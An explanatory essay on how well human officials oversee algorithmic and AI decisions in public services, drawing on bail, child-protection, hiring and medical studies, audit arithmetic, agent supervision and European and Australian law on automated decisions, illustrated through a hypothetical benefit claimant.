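A recommendation can change a decision without changing what the official believes about the case. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, also about Kentucky, the risk predictions stayed the same, but judges received an explicit recommendation only in some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which could have gone either way, even though they gave judges no new information about the risk. Albright's explanation is that the recommendations changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions.

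Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A judge who releases someone with a low risk score can cite the score if that person reoffends. Stevenson and Doleac suggest this may be why Virginia's judges gave sex offenders shorter sentences on average after the state introduced a risk score for them, even though the guidelines used the score only to authorise longer sentences.

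Judges can also protect themselves from blame by following advice to detain defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they returned to normal. The same judge could therefore detain a high-risk defendant before an election and release one with the same score soon after it. Misconduct before trial hardly changed.

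Albright's and Stevenson's results conflict less than they appear to. If most cases are not marginal, a large change in the marginal ones may produce only a small change overall. Stevenson also tracked the effect over time as it faded. Albright's finding still matters for Pike's office. If the office changes the note on her file from "income 1,800" to "refuse", its caseworkers may refuse more claims like hers even though they know no more than before.

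### Are officials right to override?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in an American city where judges could reject an algorithm's advice. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

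The study covered only 62 judges. Both the successful and the less successful judges used information outside the algorithm, but only the successful ones chose useful information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the successful judges were less likely to release people whose case files described aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although the address did little to predict misconduct.

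This result seems to contradict the one from Dane County, where following the tool in every case would have been worse than leaving the decisions to judges. The studies differ in place, method and what they compare. The Dane County researchers compared all the judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations, while Angelova and colleagues looked at the overrides. Neither the software nor the official seems reliably better, so an agency has to find out locally which one makes better decisions.

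Evidence from child protection is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a score that predicts risk to the child to help them decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

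The accident was an unusually good test because nobody had told the workers there were errors to find, though it does not show that they caught every one. They may have done better than most of the bail judges because they had the caller's account of what was happening to the child, which the score did not include. It is easier to doubt a score when it conflicts with a detailed account than when it conflicts with an out-of-state address.

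In a later randomised trial, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills gave some child protection teams access to a risk score and withheld it from others. They report in *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (2022) that children whose cases went to teams with the score had fewer hospital visits for injuries. Surprisingly, these teams directed more of their investigations towards children with low scores than the other teams did. The researchers' analysis of notes from team discussions suggests that having the score let teams concentrate on details of the allegation that it left out.

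The children were safer, although an evaluator who looked only at how often the teams followed the score would have judged the tool a failure. The improvement apparently came from workers using the score as a starting point and spending their time on information it did not capture. Pike would benefit from the same approach. A caseworker would learn nothing by checking the addition behind the figure of 1,800, but might learn a lot by asking why a school cleaner had earned so much in March.

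### Following advice that fits a prejudice

An official who often rejects advice can still treat people unfairly if the rejections favour one group. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that Virginia's scores widened racial disparities across the state, but disparities did grow in the courts where the scores seemed to have most influence. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a black defendant with the same score.

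Court records cannot show what a judge was thinking, so researchers have also tested selective adherence in experiments. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They gave people advice alongside evidence that contradicted it, and told some that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments, which is evidence against a special weakness for computers. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

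The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found no such selectivity. The researchers suspect this was because they ran it soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm had led to discrimination in childcare benefits, so civil servants may have been unusually alert. That is a reasonable guess, but civil servants may instead be less prone to such selectivity than other people even in normal times.

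The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked the professionals to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

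Some of the professionals had no AI, some had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" tool that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told people with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Even so, the professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often.

The choice of tool affected the applicants. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair tool they favoured neither sex, and with the generic tool they favoured men. Yet they often didn't follow either tool's advice. Even when a tool rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

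Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. The label fits the low rate of agreement, but an agency could wrongly conclude from it that officials who distrust a tool are safe from its biases. A tool that is always biased in the same direction can change the overall result even when most people ignore it most of the time.

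The researchers also conclude that people overrode the fair tool to suit their own preferences. Their figures only partly support this. People's stated preferences did influence their choices, but just as strongly without AI as with it.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found a more hopeful result among Danish recruiters, who could look at a list of AI suggestions or skip it. The study covered 58,765 candidate searches between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters' own searches were fairer to both genders than the AI's lists. The fairest results came when recruiters looked at the suggestions first and then searched for more people themselves.

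There are reasons not to compare this result directly with the European experiment's. The Danish recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so searches with suggestions may have differed from those without in other ways. More importantly, the website hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, so a recruiter who preferred men could not easily accept or reject suggestions on that basis. Hiding such details is therefore one remedy for selective adherence when officials don't need them. When they do, the agency can compare how often officials override the advice for different groups. If caseworkers overturn 30% of wrong refusals for office workers and 10% for cleaners, telling all caseworkers to be more sceptical will not close the gap.

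### Does reliance grow with time?

Most experiments last less than an hour, while an official may use the same software for years. Findings differ on how its influence changes over that time. In Virginia and Kentucky, the influence of the scores declined, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that the Virginian result should calm fears of automation bias. But the judges there may have lost interest because the scores gave them little useful information. Officials could come to rely more on a tool that is usually right and saves them an hour a day.

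*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people relied on AI more over time if it gave them direct answers instead of helping them think. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Kaya and Bogers mention a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of what he called "falling asleep at the wheel," in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better.

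Both findings suggest that improving a tool may make the remaining errors harder to catch. If the benefit office's software is wrong about one claim in five, caseworkers will keep checking. If it is wrong about one in 500, they may stop, and the wrong claim could be Pike's. The total number of errors would still fall a great deal, so this is not a reason to keep bad software, but an agency cannot count on officials to check as carefully after an upgrade. It can test this by putting a few known errors into the queue and seeing how many officials notice.

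Better advice does not always make people pay less attention. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, participants who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately on average than those who did not, but still significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. When the risk was high, the score also affected their predictions about black and white defendants differently.

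Field evidence on officials who take advice from language models is still scarce. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, a model from 2024, in place of the PSA. They gave it the same facts about each person in the Dane County trial and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It would have ordered unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. But current models are far more capable, and the researchers tested the model's own decisions rather than its effect on judges who read its advice.

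A language model's advice could affect officials quite differently from a score. A PSA printout gives a judge numbers and a short recommendation, but the judge still has to find reasons. A language model can supply a page of fluent reasons for refusing Pike's claim, which a caseworker could paste into the decision letter. Spatola's results on direct answers make this a concern, although caseworkers may not respond as his participants did.

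### What an override rate can prove

An agency's override rate, the share of AI outputs its officials reject, is much weaker evidence that they think for themselves than it appears to be. The rate is easy to collect, and an agency that wants to show its officials' independence will be tempted to quote it.

Suppose the benefit office's software produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and caseworkers override 20. Even if every override corrects an error, caseworkers correct only 20 of the 100 errors. In general, the share of errors that officials correct is at most the override rate (here 2%) divided by the error rate (here 10%).

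The actual share may be much lower because officials can also override correct outputs. In the table, officials can only grant or refuse a claim, so overriding a correct output always creates an error.

| How good the 20 overrides are | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them are right | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Half of them are right | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Caseworkers pick claims at random | 2 | 18 | 116 |
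| None of them are right | 0 | 20 | 120 |

The office would report an override rate of 2% in every row. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *r* the override rate and *p* the share of overrides that are right, the final error rate is *e* − *r*(2*p* − 1). Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Picking claims at random raises the error rate here because 90% of the software's outputs were correct. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues made overrides about as good as random ones, so the row for random picks is plausible.

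A higher rate of departure from the advice is not necessarily better. The Utah judges who saw the PSA departed from its recommendation in about 52% of cases, so they were not rubber-stamping it, but their decisions were not necessarily right. A low rate may be fine if the software is seldom wrong.

The rate alone is also a poor measure of how much the software influences decisions. In Dane County, judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in about 25% of cases when they had seen it and 30% when they had not. Only this comparison showed that the recommendation had changed few decisions. An agency could make the same comparison by hiding the output from caseworkers in a random selection of claims.

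To find out whether the overrides are right, the agency also needs to have the claims judged independently of the software and the original caseworker. It could ask experienced officials to decide a random sample, showing them the evidence but not the software's output or the original decision. The sample should include claims where the caseworker agreed with the software, because those contain the errors that nobody caught. Experienced officials make mistakes too, but they can check Pike's payslips to see whether she earned less than 1,100 a month. In bail cases, even they could not say what a jailed person would have done if released.

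The agency should then check which kinds of claims the errors affect. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 claims came from people with late wages, and the software got all of them wrong. The caseworkers' 20 overrides might all be right but concern other claims, such as ones with misspelt names. The office could truthfully report that every override had corrected a mistake, even though Pike had still lost her rent support.

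## What can a supervisor of many automated decisions catch?

In a human-on-the-loop office, results take effect unless a supervisor steps in, so nobody looks at most claims. The supervisor has to guess from a screen of pending results which claims need a full check, and will miss any error that looks ordinary on that screen.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose Joan Pike's benefit office makes 10,000 decisions in eleven days and 200 of them are wrong, a *base rate* of 2%. The supervisor can flag a decision, which holds it back for a full check. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong decisions that the supervisor flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right decisions that he or she flags by mistake. A hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% give these results:

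| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Right decisions | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All decisions | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

Most of the flags are false alarms, because 5% of the right decisions is far more than 70% of the wrong ones. At ten minutes a flag, the checks take 105 hours, or more than nine hours a day, but the supervisor has only the afternoon. Even if every check reaches the right answer, 60 people receive a wrong decision. The flags are still useful, because checking all 10,000 decisions would take about 1,670 hours.

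As the software improves, each remaining error takes longer to find. If only 20 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, the same supervisor would flag 14 of them along with 499 correct ones. Catching each error would take about six hours of checking instead of 45 minutes. A supervisor who finds nothing wrong with 97% of the flagged decisions may well stop taking the flags seriously.

A supervisor might miss errors for two reasons, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate using signal detection theory, a method from psychology. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. *Response bias* is how readily the person reports an error, given the same evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity, set out in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),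 where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who flags at random scores 0. The supervisor in the example scores about 2.2.

The office can catch more errors by having the supervisor flag more cases or by improving sensitivity, but the first takes about three times as many hours of checking. If the office tells the supervisor to flag anything slightly doubtful and sensitivity stays the same, a hit rate of 90% comes with a false-alarm rate of about 19%. The supervisor would then raise some 2,020 flags, which take nearly 340 hours to check. If the office improves the screen, for example by showing Pike's two blank months beside the figure of 1,800, sensitivity might rise to 3. The supervisor would then catch 91% of the errors in about 112 hours, with no more false alarms than before.

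Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors, along with inaccurate ones, and point out that nobody can detect unfairness without first choosing a standard for it. Suppose the office refuses 30% of cleaners and 20% of office workers. A supervisor who thinks both groups should have the same refusal rate will report a problem. Another may think that eligible people in both groups should face the same risk of a wrong refusal, and will want to know how many of the refused cleaners were eligible. Two equally observant supervisors could therefore disagree about whether there is anything to report. The office has to choose a standard before it can measure how well either of them detects unfairness.

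### Attention over a long afternoon

The supervisor's hit rate is unlikely to stay at 70% from lunch until evening. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published laboratory studies in which people watched for brief, occasional signals. They detected fewer as time went on, and the decline was already robust after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15.

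Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A memo reminding supervisors to stay alert is therefore probably useless. Telling them each day which of their flags were right might help, and the office has that information once it has checked them.

Researchers disagree about what declines. Some early work suggested that people watching a slow stream of events mainly become more reluctant to report a signal, while people watching a fast stream also become worse at recognising one. Critics replied that part of this apparent loss of sensitivity is a statistical artefact, because false alarms are often too rare at the start to fall much further. People may also stop looking. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once. The cause matters to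 an office because telling a supervisor to flag more cases could help if the supervisor is reluctant, but not if they are daydreaming.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and the effect has proved hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that real targets make up well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks. The calculation for the better software was therefore probably too optimistic in assuming that the hit rate would stay at 70% when errors became ten times rarer.

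These experiments used flashes, clock hands and X-ray images. The effects may differ in size in a benefit office, where a pending refusal stays on the screen until midnight and the supervisor can return to it. A recent medical trial is somewhat closer to those conditions, because its participants could take as long as they liked over each case.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system that became steadily less accurate. The system correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. The participants' accuracy with its help fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned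 unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording alone before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy stayed steady, so they would have done better in the later rounds without the AI. Yet their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, and they tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

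Making a judgement first did not protect people from bad advice. On the last ten recordings, participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This casts doubt on whether a caseworker checks better by reading the payslips before the software's note. That order may still work for payslips, because a blank month is much easier to be sure about than a faint heart murmur, but an office that adopts it should test whether it helps.

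### Auditing a random sample

An audit can catch errors that nobody suspects. Auditors pick files at random, decide each one afresh and count the errors. Suppose they check 300 files and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean files would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit at that confidence level after *n* clean files is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

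An audit of this size measures errors well but corrects very few. If 200 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. The audit won't help the other 194 people unless the office looks for similar cases.

A clean sample is also weak evidence about small groups. Suppose people with late wages make up 1% of claimants in an ordinary month. A sample of 300 will contain about three of their files. If the software gets half of this group's claims wrong and all other claims right, the overall error rate is 0.5%, and the auditors will find no errors about 22% of the time. Even if all three files are clean, the error rate among people like Pike could be as high as 63%, at the same 95% confidence.

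The remedy is to sample the group separately. The 10,000 would include only 100 late-paid claimants, and checking them all would take less than 17 hours. But somebody has to think to check late wages as a category, and the office has to be able to find these people in its data.

The auditors also have to check whether each claimant was entitled to the money, because Pike's file will pass if they only rerun the latest-month rule.

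### Odd files and shifting patterns

Someone who opens Pike's file can see that two months are blank. A chart of refusals cannot show this, because hers is one refusal among many. It can show patterns that no single file does, such as a rise in refusals since Tuesday or an unusually high rate of refusals for cleaners. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and change the system.

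A reviewer who catches an error before midnight spares that claimant any harm. But the reviewer may treat it as a one-off, while the same fault keeps causing wrongful refusals in the files nobody opens. Someone watching the totals can stop the fault for everyone, but only after it has harmed enough people for a pattern to show.

As a rough calculation, suppose the office normally refuses 180 of its 900 claims a day, and the daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of 12. A fault then adds a fixed number of wrong refusals each day, and the supervisor acts once the running total is three standard deviations above normal.

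| Extra wrong refusals a day | Days until the supervisor acts | People wrongly refused by then |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | 36 |
| 9 | 16 | 144 |
| 3 | 144 | 432 |
| 1 | 1,296 | 1,296 |

With *d* extra refusals a day, the excess after *n* days is *dn*, while three standard deviations of the running total come to 36√*n*. The excess reaches that level after (36/*d*)² days, by which time the fault has harmed 1,296/*d* people. A smaller fault therefore harms more people before anyone notices it. The table makes detection look easier than it would be, because a supervisor would not know when to start counting and would also see refusals rise and fall for legitimate reasons, such as a pay rise.

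Counting groups separately can reveal a fault much sooner. About nine late-paid people claim each day, and the office would normally refuse about two of them. If it suddenly refused all nine, a chart for that group would show the fault on the first day. But an office that watches 1,000 groups at the same threshold should expect at least one false alarm on a typical day, so it again needs people to check flags that are mostly false.

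A fault present since launch produces no change over time, because the normal level already includes it. The latest-month rule is a fault of this kind, but a comparison with similar claimants who were paid on time could still expose it.

The two kinds of review work best when each informs the other. Gaube and colleagues recommend that people who handle single cases report problems to those who oversee the whole system. If the caseworker who corrects Pike's claim also reports why it was wrong, the office can search its records for every claimant with blank months followed by a large payment, without waiting for a chart to show the problem. Schlicker and colleagues write that hospitals and developers may be better able than busy physicians to notice malfunctions, because they can track changes across many patients.

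### What the person can contribute to the result

Detecting an error helps only if the design gives the person a way to act on it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies designs using the *oracle machine*, an idea from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer; here, the source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if the answer can affect which results are still possible, so a question whose answer the program ignores does not count.

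- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries. The person can halt the program but cannot otherwise change what it produces. Its result is a "total function" of the input, fixed without the person.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the result. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In *involved interaction* there are several real queries, perhaps without any fixed limit, and the program keeps working with the answers. This is a Turing reduction.

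In Pike's office, a supervisor who can only stop a refusal does trivial monitoring, while an officer who receives a draft and chooses the outcome takes an endpoint action. The interaction would count as involved if the software detected the blank months, prompted a caseworker to say whether the school had paid late, and used the answer to determine what to ask or calculate next.

Under this classification, an approval queue with only "approve" and "stop" buttons is trivial monitoring, which the loop terms don't show, even though no decision takes effect until the officer acts. Stopping is also not always safe. Stopping a car usually ends the danger, but stopping Pike's refusal leaves her with no decision and no money for the rent.

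Chiodo and colleagues observe that a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of all the possible combinations of answers. In practice, nobody could use that list, because it would have more than a million entries.

Time also limits what a supervisor can catch. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, a case that Chiodo and colleagues class as trivial monitoring. The system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before it. The driver had been looking down, but even an attentive driver could have done little with so late a warning.

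Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question gives some insight into what the program is doing, so one large black box becomes several small ones. But they argue that after a long exchange, it is hard to tell which answer, or which stretch of computing between answers, caused a bad result. In an endpoint design, it is clear who made the last choice, but that person may have no idea how the program reached its output. They call this trade-off between explaining a result and attributing responsibility for it unavoidable.

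Calling the trade-off between clear explanation and clear attribution "unavoidable" seems too strong. Pike's refusal came from a fixed rule. If an officer approved it as an endpoint action, an auditor could explain exactly where the 1,800 came from and name the officer who accepted it. A simple program can thus offer both, so the trade-off cannot follow from the type of design alone.

Long exchanges can also be easier to untangle than the argument implies. Suppose the software asks a caseworker five questions and the caseworker wrongly answers that the school paid on time. An auditor can rerun the claim with only that answer changed. If the refusal turns into an award, the wrong answer caused the refusal. This test can fail if two wrong answers are each enough to cause a refusal, because correcting only one changes nothing, or if an AI model asks different questions the second time. Chiodo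 and colleagues are therefore right that a record of the answers may not reveal their effect, but designers can reduce this practical difficulty by keeping the exact version of the model and a log of each step.

Tracing an outcome to a person's click also does not show that the person deserves the blame. An officer with four seconds per claim makes the final decision but has almost no chance to make a good one. Chiodo and colleagues warn against using such people as scapegoats.

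### Agents that complete many steps

An AI agent in the benefit office might fetch the payroll data, match it to Pike, read her payslips, work out her income, apply the limit, draft the letter and send it. A mistake at any step can spoil the result. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right about 82% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes. A person who approves the letter at the end sees none of the earlier steps.

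Adding more approval requests may not help. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked to let an agent continue stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Reading everything the agent does is also impractical, because it produces plans, reasoning and exchanges with other software faster than anyone can follow. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent to follow its plan. They also cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator has for when it fails.

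*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such supervision by having 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8).

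Participants who found the defects also spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An office that judges supervisors by clicks and keystrokes could therefore conclude that its most careful supervisors are working the least.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had obviously failed. When one correct task came between, they caught 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and most participants were not expert programmers, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The pattern is still worrying for a benefit office, where a supervisor might see hundreds of sound decisions between two bad ones.

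Many organisations let agents run only briefly without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Britain's ICO set out its current expectations for agents in October 2026, while asking organisations for evidence. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO wants organisations to assess the whole chain of steps, not only the last, and warns that human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful human involvement. The ICO also expects organisations to be able to reconstruct what an agent did.

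### When the system prepares the file

Officials can make every decision themselves and still be unable to see the errors. Suppose a language model reads everything Pike has sent in and writes a one-page summary for a caseworker. The summary gives her latest monthly income as 1,800, cites the payroll record and concludes that she is over the limit. Every sentence in it is true, but it leaves out the two blank months and an email from the school apologising for the delay.

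*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes this danger in policing, where forces are considering using language models to summarise statements and intelligence. A summary can omit or overemphasise evidence, and so mislead even though no single part of it is wrong. The model also gives fluent reasons for its conclusion, but these may not be what led to it.

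To a caseworker who has only the summary, Pike's page looks the same as that of someone who really earns 1,800 every month, so the caseworker will flag both at the same rate. In signal detection theory, this means that the hit rate for errors of this kind equals the false-alarm rate, and *d′* is zero. More training, time or courage will not help until the caseworker opens the original documents. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues treat the availability of information as a precondition of oversight, separate from a person's skill at noticing and interpreting it.

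### Does checking cost the time that automation saved?

Relins and Birks argue that human review of machine-written summaries and analyses is incoherent. An official given a risk score still has to weigh it against facts the tool did not have, but a summary or analysis replaces the official's own thinking. To find a mistake in it, the reviewer must either already know the right answer, in which case the machine's version was unnecessary, or work it out independently, which means doing the work again. An agency therefore cannot have both the full savings and full oversight.

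Fully checking AI summaries can take longer than deciding claims without them. Suppose a caseworker needs an hour to decide a claim from the original documents, so 10,000 claims take 10,000 hours. If caseworkers spend five minutes reading each AI summary and then repeat the whole analysis, they need about 10,800 hours. If they read only the summaries, they need about 830 hours but cannot catch what the summaries leave out.

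One reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A caseworker may need twenty minutes to find Pike's payslips in a disordered file but only one minute to confirm an amount if the summary links to the right page. This reply is good for facts in the summary but weaker for omissions, since a caseworker cannot follow a link to a document the summary does not mention. A list of every document in the file, marking those the model did not use, would help.

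An office also does not need to check every file equally thoroughly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. An office that compared only their accuracy would have missed this large difference in staff time. If the benefit office skimmed every claim and fully checked 30% of them, it would need about 3,800 hours instead of 10,000.

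But 76% is far too low a target for rent support, and a stricter one would presumably require more review. Selective checking also depends on knowing which files to check. Pike's summary contains nothing suspicious, so it is likely to be among the 70% that caseworkers only skim. The office would still need to redo a random sample of files from the original documents to learn how often its summaries are misleading. That audit would protect Pike only if it included her file, or if the auditors found the same fault in another file and searched for more cases of it.

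Checking can even make the result worse, as it did when most of the bail judges overrode their algorithm. In the first round of the heart-sound trial, the AI alone was right about 90% of the time, while the participants using it were right 81% of the time. But an AI's advantage can disappear without the reviewers noticing, as it did later in the same trial.

Savings and oversight conflict most when the model takes over the judgement. An office could instead use it to find the payslips, put them in order and mark the months with no pay, without writing a conclusion. This would save less than promised, but the caseworker would still avoid the twenty-minute search and would see the two blank months before deciding.

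## When may a government give a system's output legal force?

A caseworker who refuses Joan Pike's claim uses a power that the law gives to officials. If the benefit office's software refuses the claim instead, no official has used that power, so the refusal needs another legal basis. Without one, a court might find that the office has made no decision, as the Australian judges found with Pintarich's letter. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR also usually prevents public bodies from automating significant decisions without a statute authorising it.

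Countries have settled this differently. Sweden generally allows automated decisions, while Finland and Germany allow them only where nobody has to weigh the individual case. Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as an official's decision. In Canada, the human role depends on how much harm a decision could do.

### A general permission in Sweden

The shortest rule is section 28 of *The Administrative Procedure Act* (2017), in the Government of Sweden's English version. It allows one officer or several together to decide a case, or the decision to "be made automatically". The section has no provisions on discretion, machine learning or the type of case, but a more specific law can set a different rule.

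An authority that automates its decisions still has its other duties under the Act. Before deciding, it must normally show the person the material that matters and let them comment. If the benefit office had to tell Pike that it was about to refuse her because she earned 1,800 in March, she could reply that this was three months' wages. The authority may skip this step if it is "obviously unnecessary", so whether someone like Pike gets to comment can depend on how the people who set up the software interpret those two words. The authority must also normally give reasons for a decision that affects someone noticeably. If the authority later considers a decision obviously wrong, it must change the decision, provided it can do so quickly, easily and without harming any party.

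The authority must record which person or persons took each written decision, but the Act does not explain what to record when the decision was automatic and no person took it.

### Finland and Germany exclude individual judgement

Finnish tax and social insurance offices issued automated decisions for years before the general law on administrative procedure mentioned them. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) describes how the parliamentary ombudsman and a constitutional committee objected, and how parliament responded with general legislation in 2023. According to the paper, an authority may automate "cases that do not include any aspects that require case-by-case consideration", or cases in which an official has already considered those aspects.

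The second possibility is useful for claims like Pike's. Suppose the law based her award on her *normal* monthly income. An officer could read her payslips and enter 600, and the software could then calculate the award and issue it. To automate the whole decision, the office would need an income rule that requires no judgment.

Finland also restricts which technology may decide a case. Only rules that people have defined may do so, which means machine learning can assist an official but not replace one. The authority must document the rules, show how it ensures that they do not discriminate unlawfully, and record who is responsible for each task, partly because Finnish officials are personally liable for their acts. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, publishes its decisions to deploy automated procedures and passes cases that don't meet the conditions to an officer. PRH does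 not count a draft that an officer verifies and finalises as an automated decision. The Finnish restrictions would therefore not apply to an approval queue, even if the officer checked the drafts poorly.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act similarly allows a fully automatic decision only if another law permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. But as Mäntylä and colleagues point out, the German limit does not require rules written by people, so a system could learn from data, which may make its behaviour harder to predict. France's Constitutional Council requires whoever is responsible for a system to be able to explain the process to the person concerned, individually and in terms they can understand. That would rule out some systems that German law might allow, even in cases that involve little or no discretion.

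### Treating the computer's decision as an official's

Australian statutes often contain a *deeming provision*, which treats a computer's decision as that of a named office-holder. This avoids the problem in *Pintarich*, because it no longer matters whether anybody reached a conclusion about the case. Pike could appeal against the midnight refusal as if the head of the agency had made it. She would know whose decision it was in law, though that person would probably know nothing about her case.

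A deeming provision does not by itself make a decision good. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, count 46 provisions that let computers make decisions under Australian Acts as of 2024. They complain that these provisions were introduced one at a time, without consistent safeguards and many without any.

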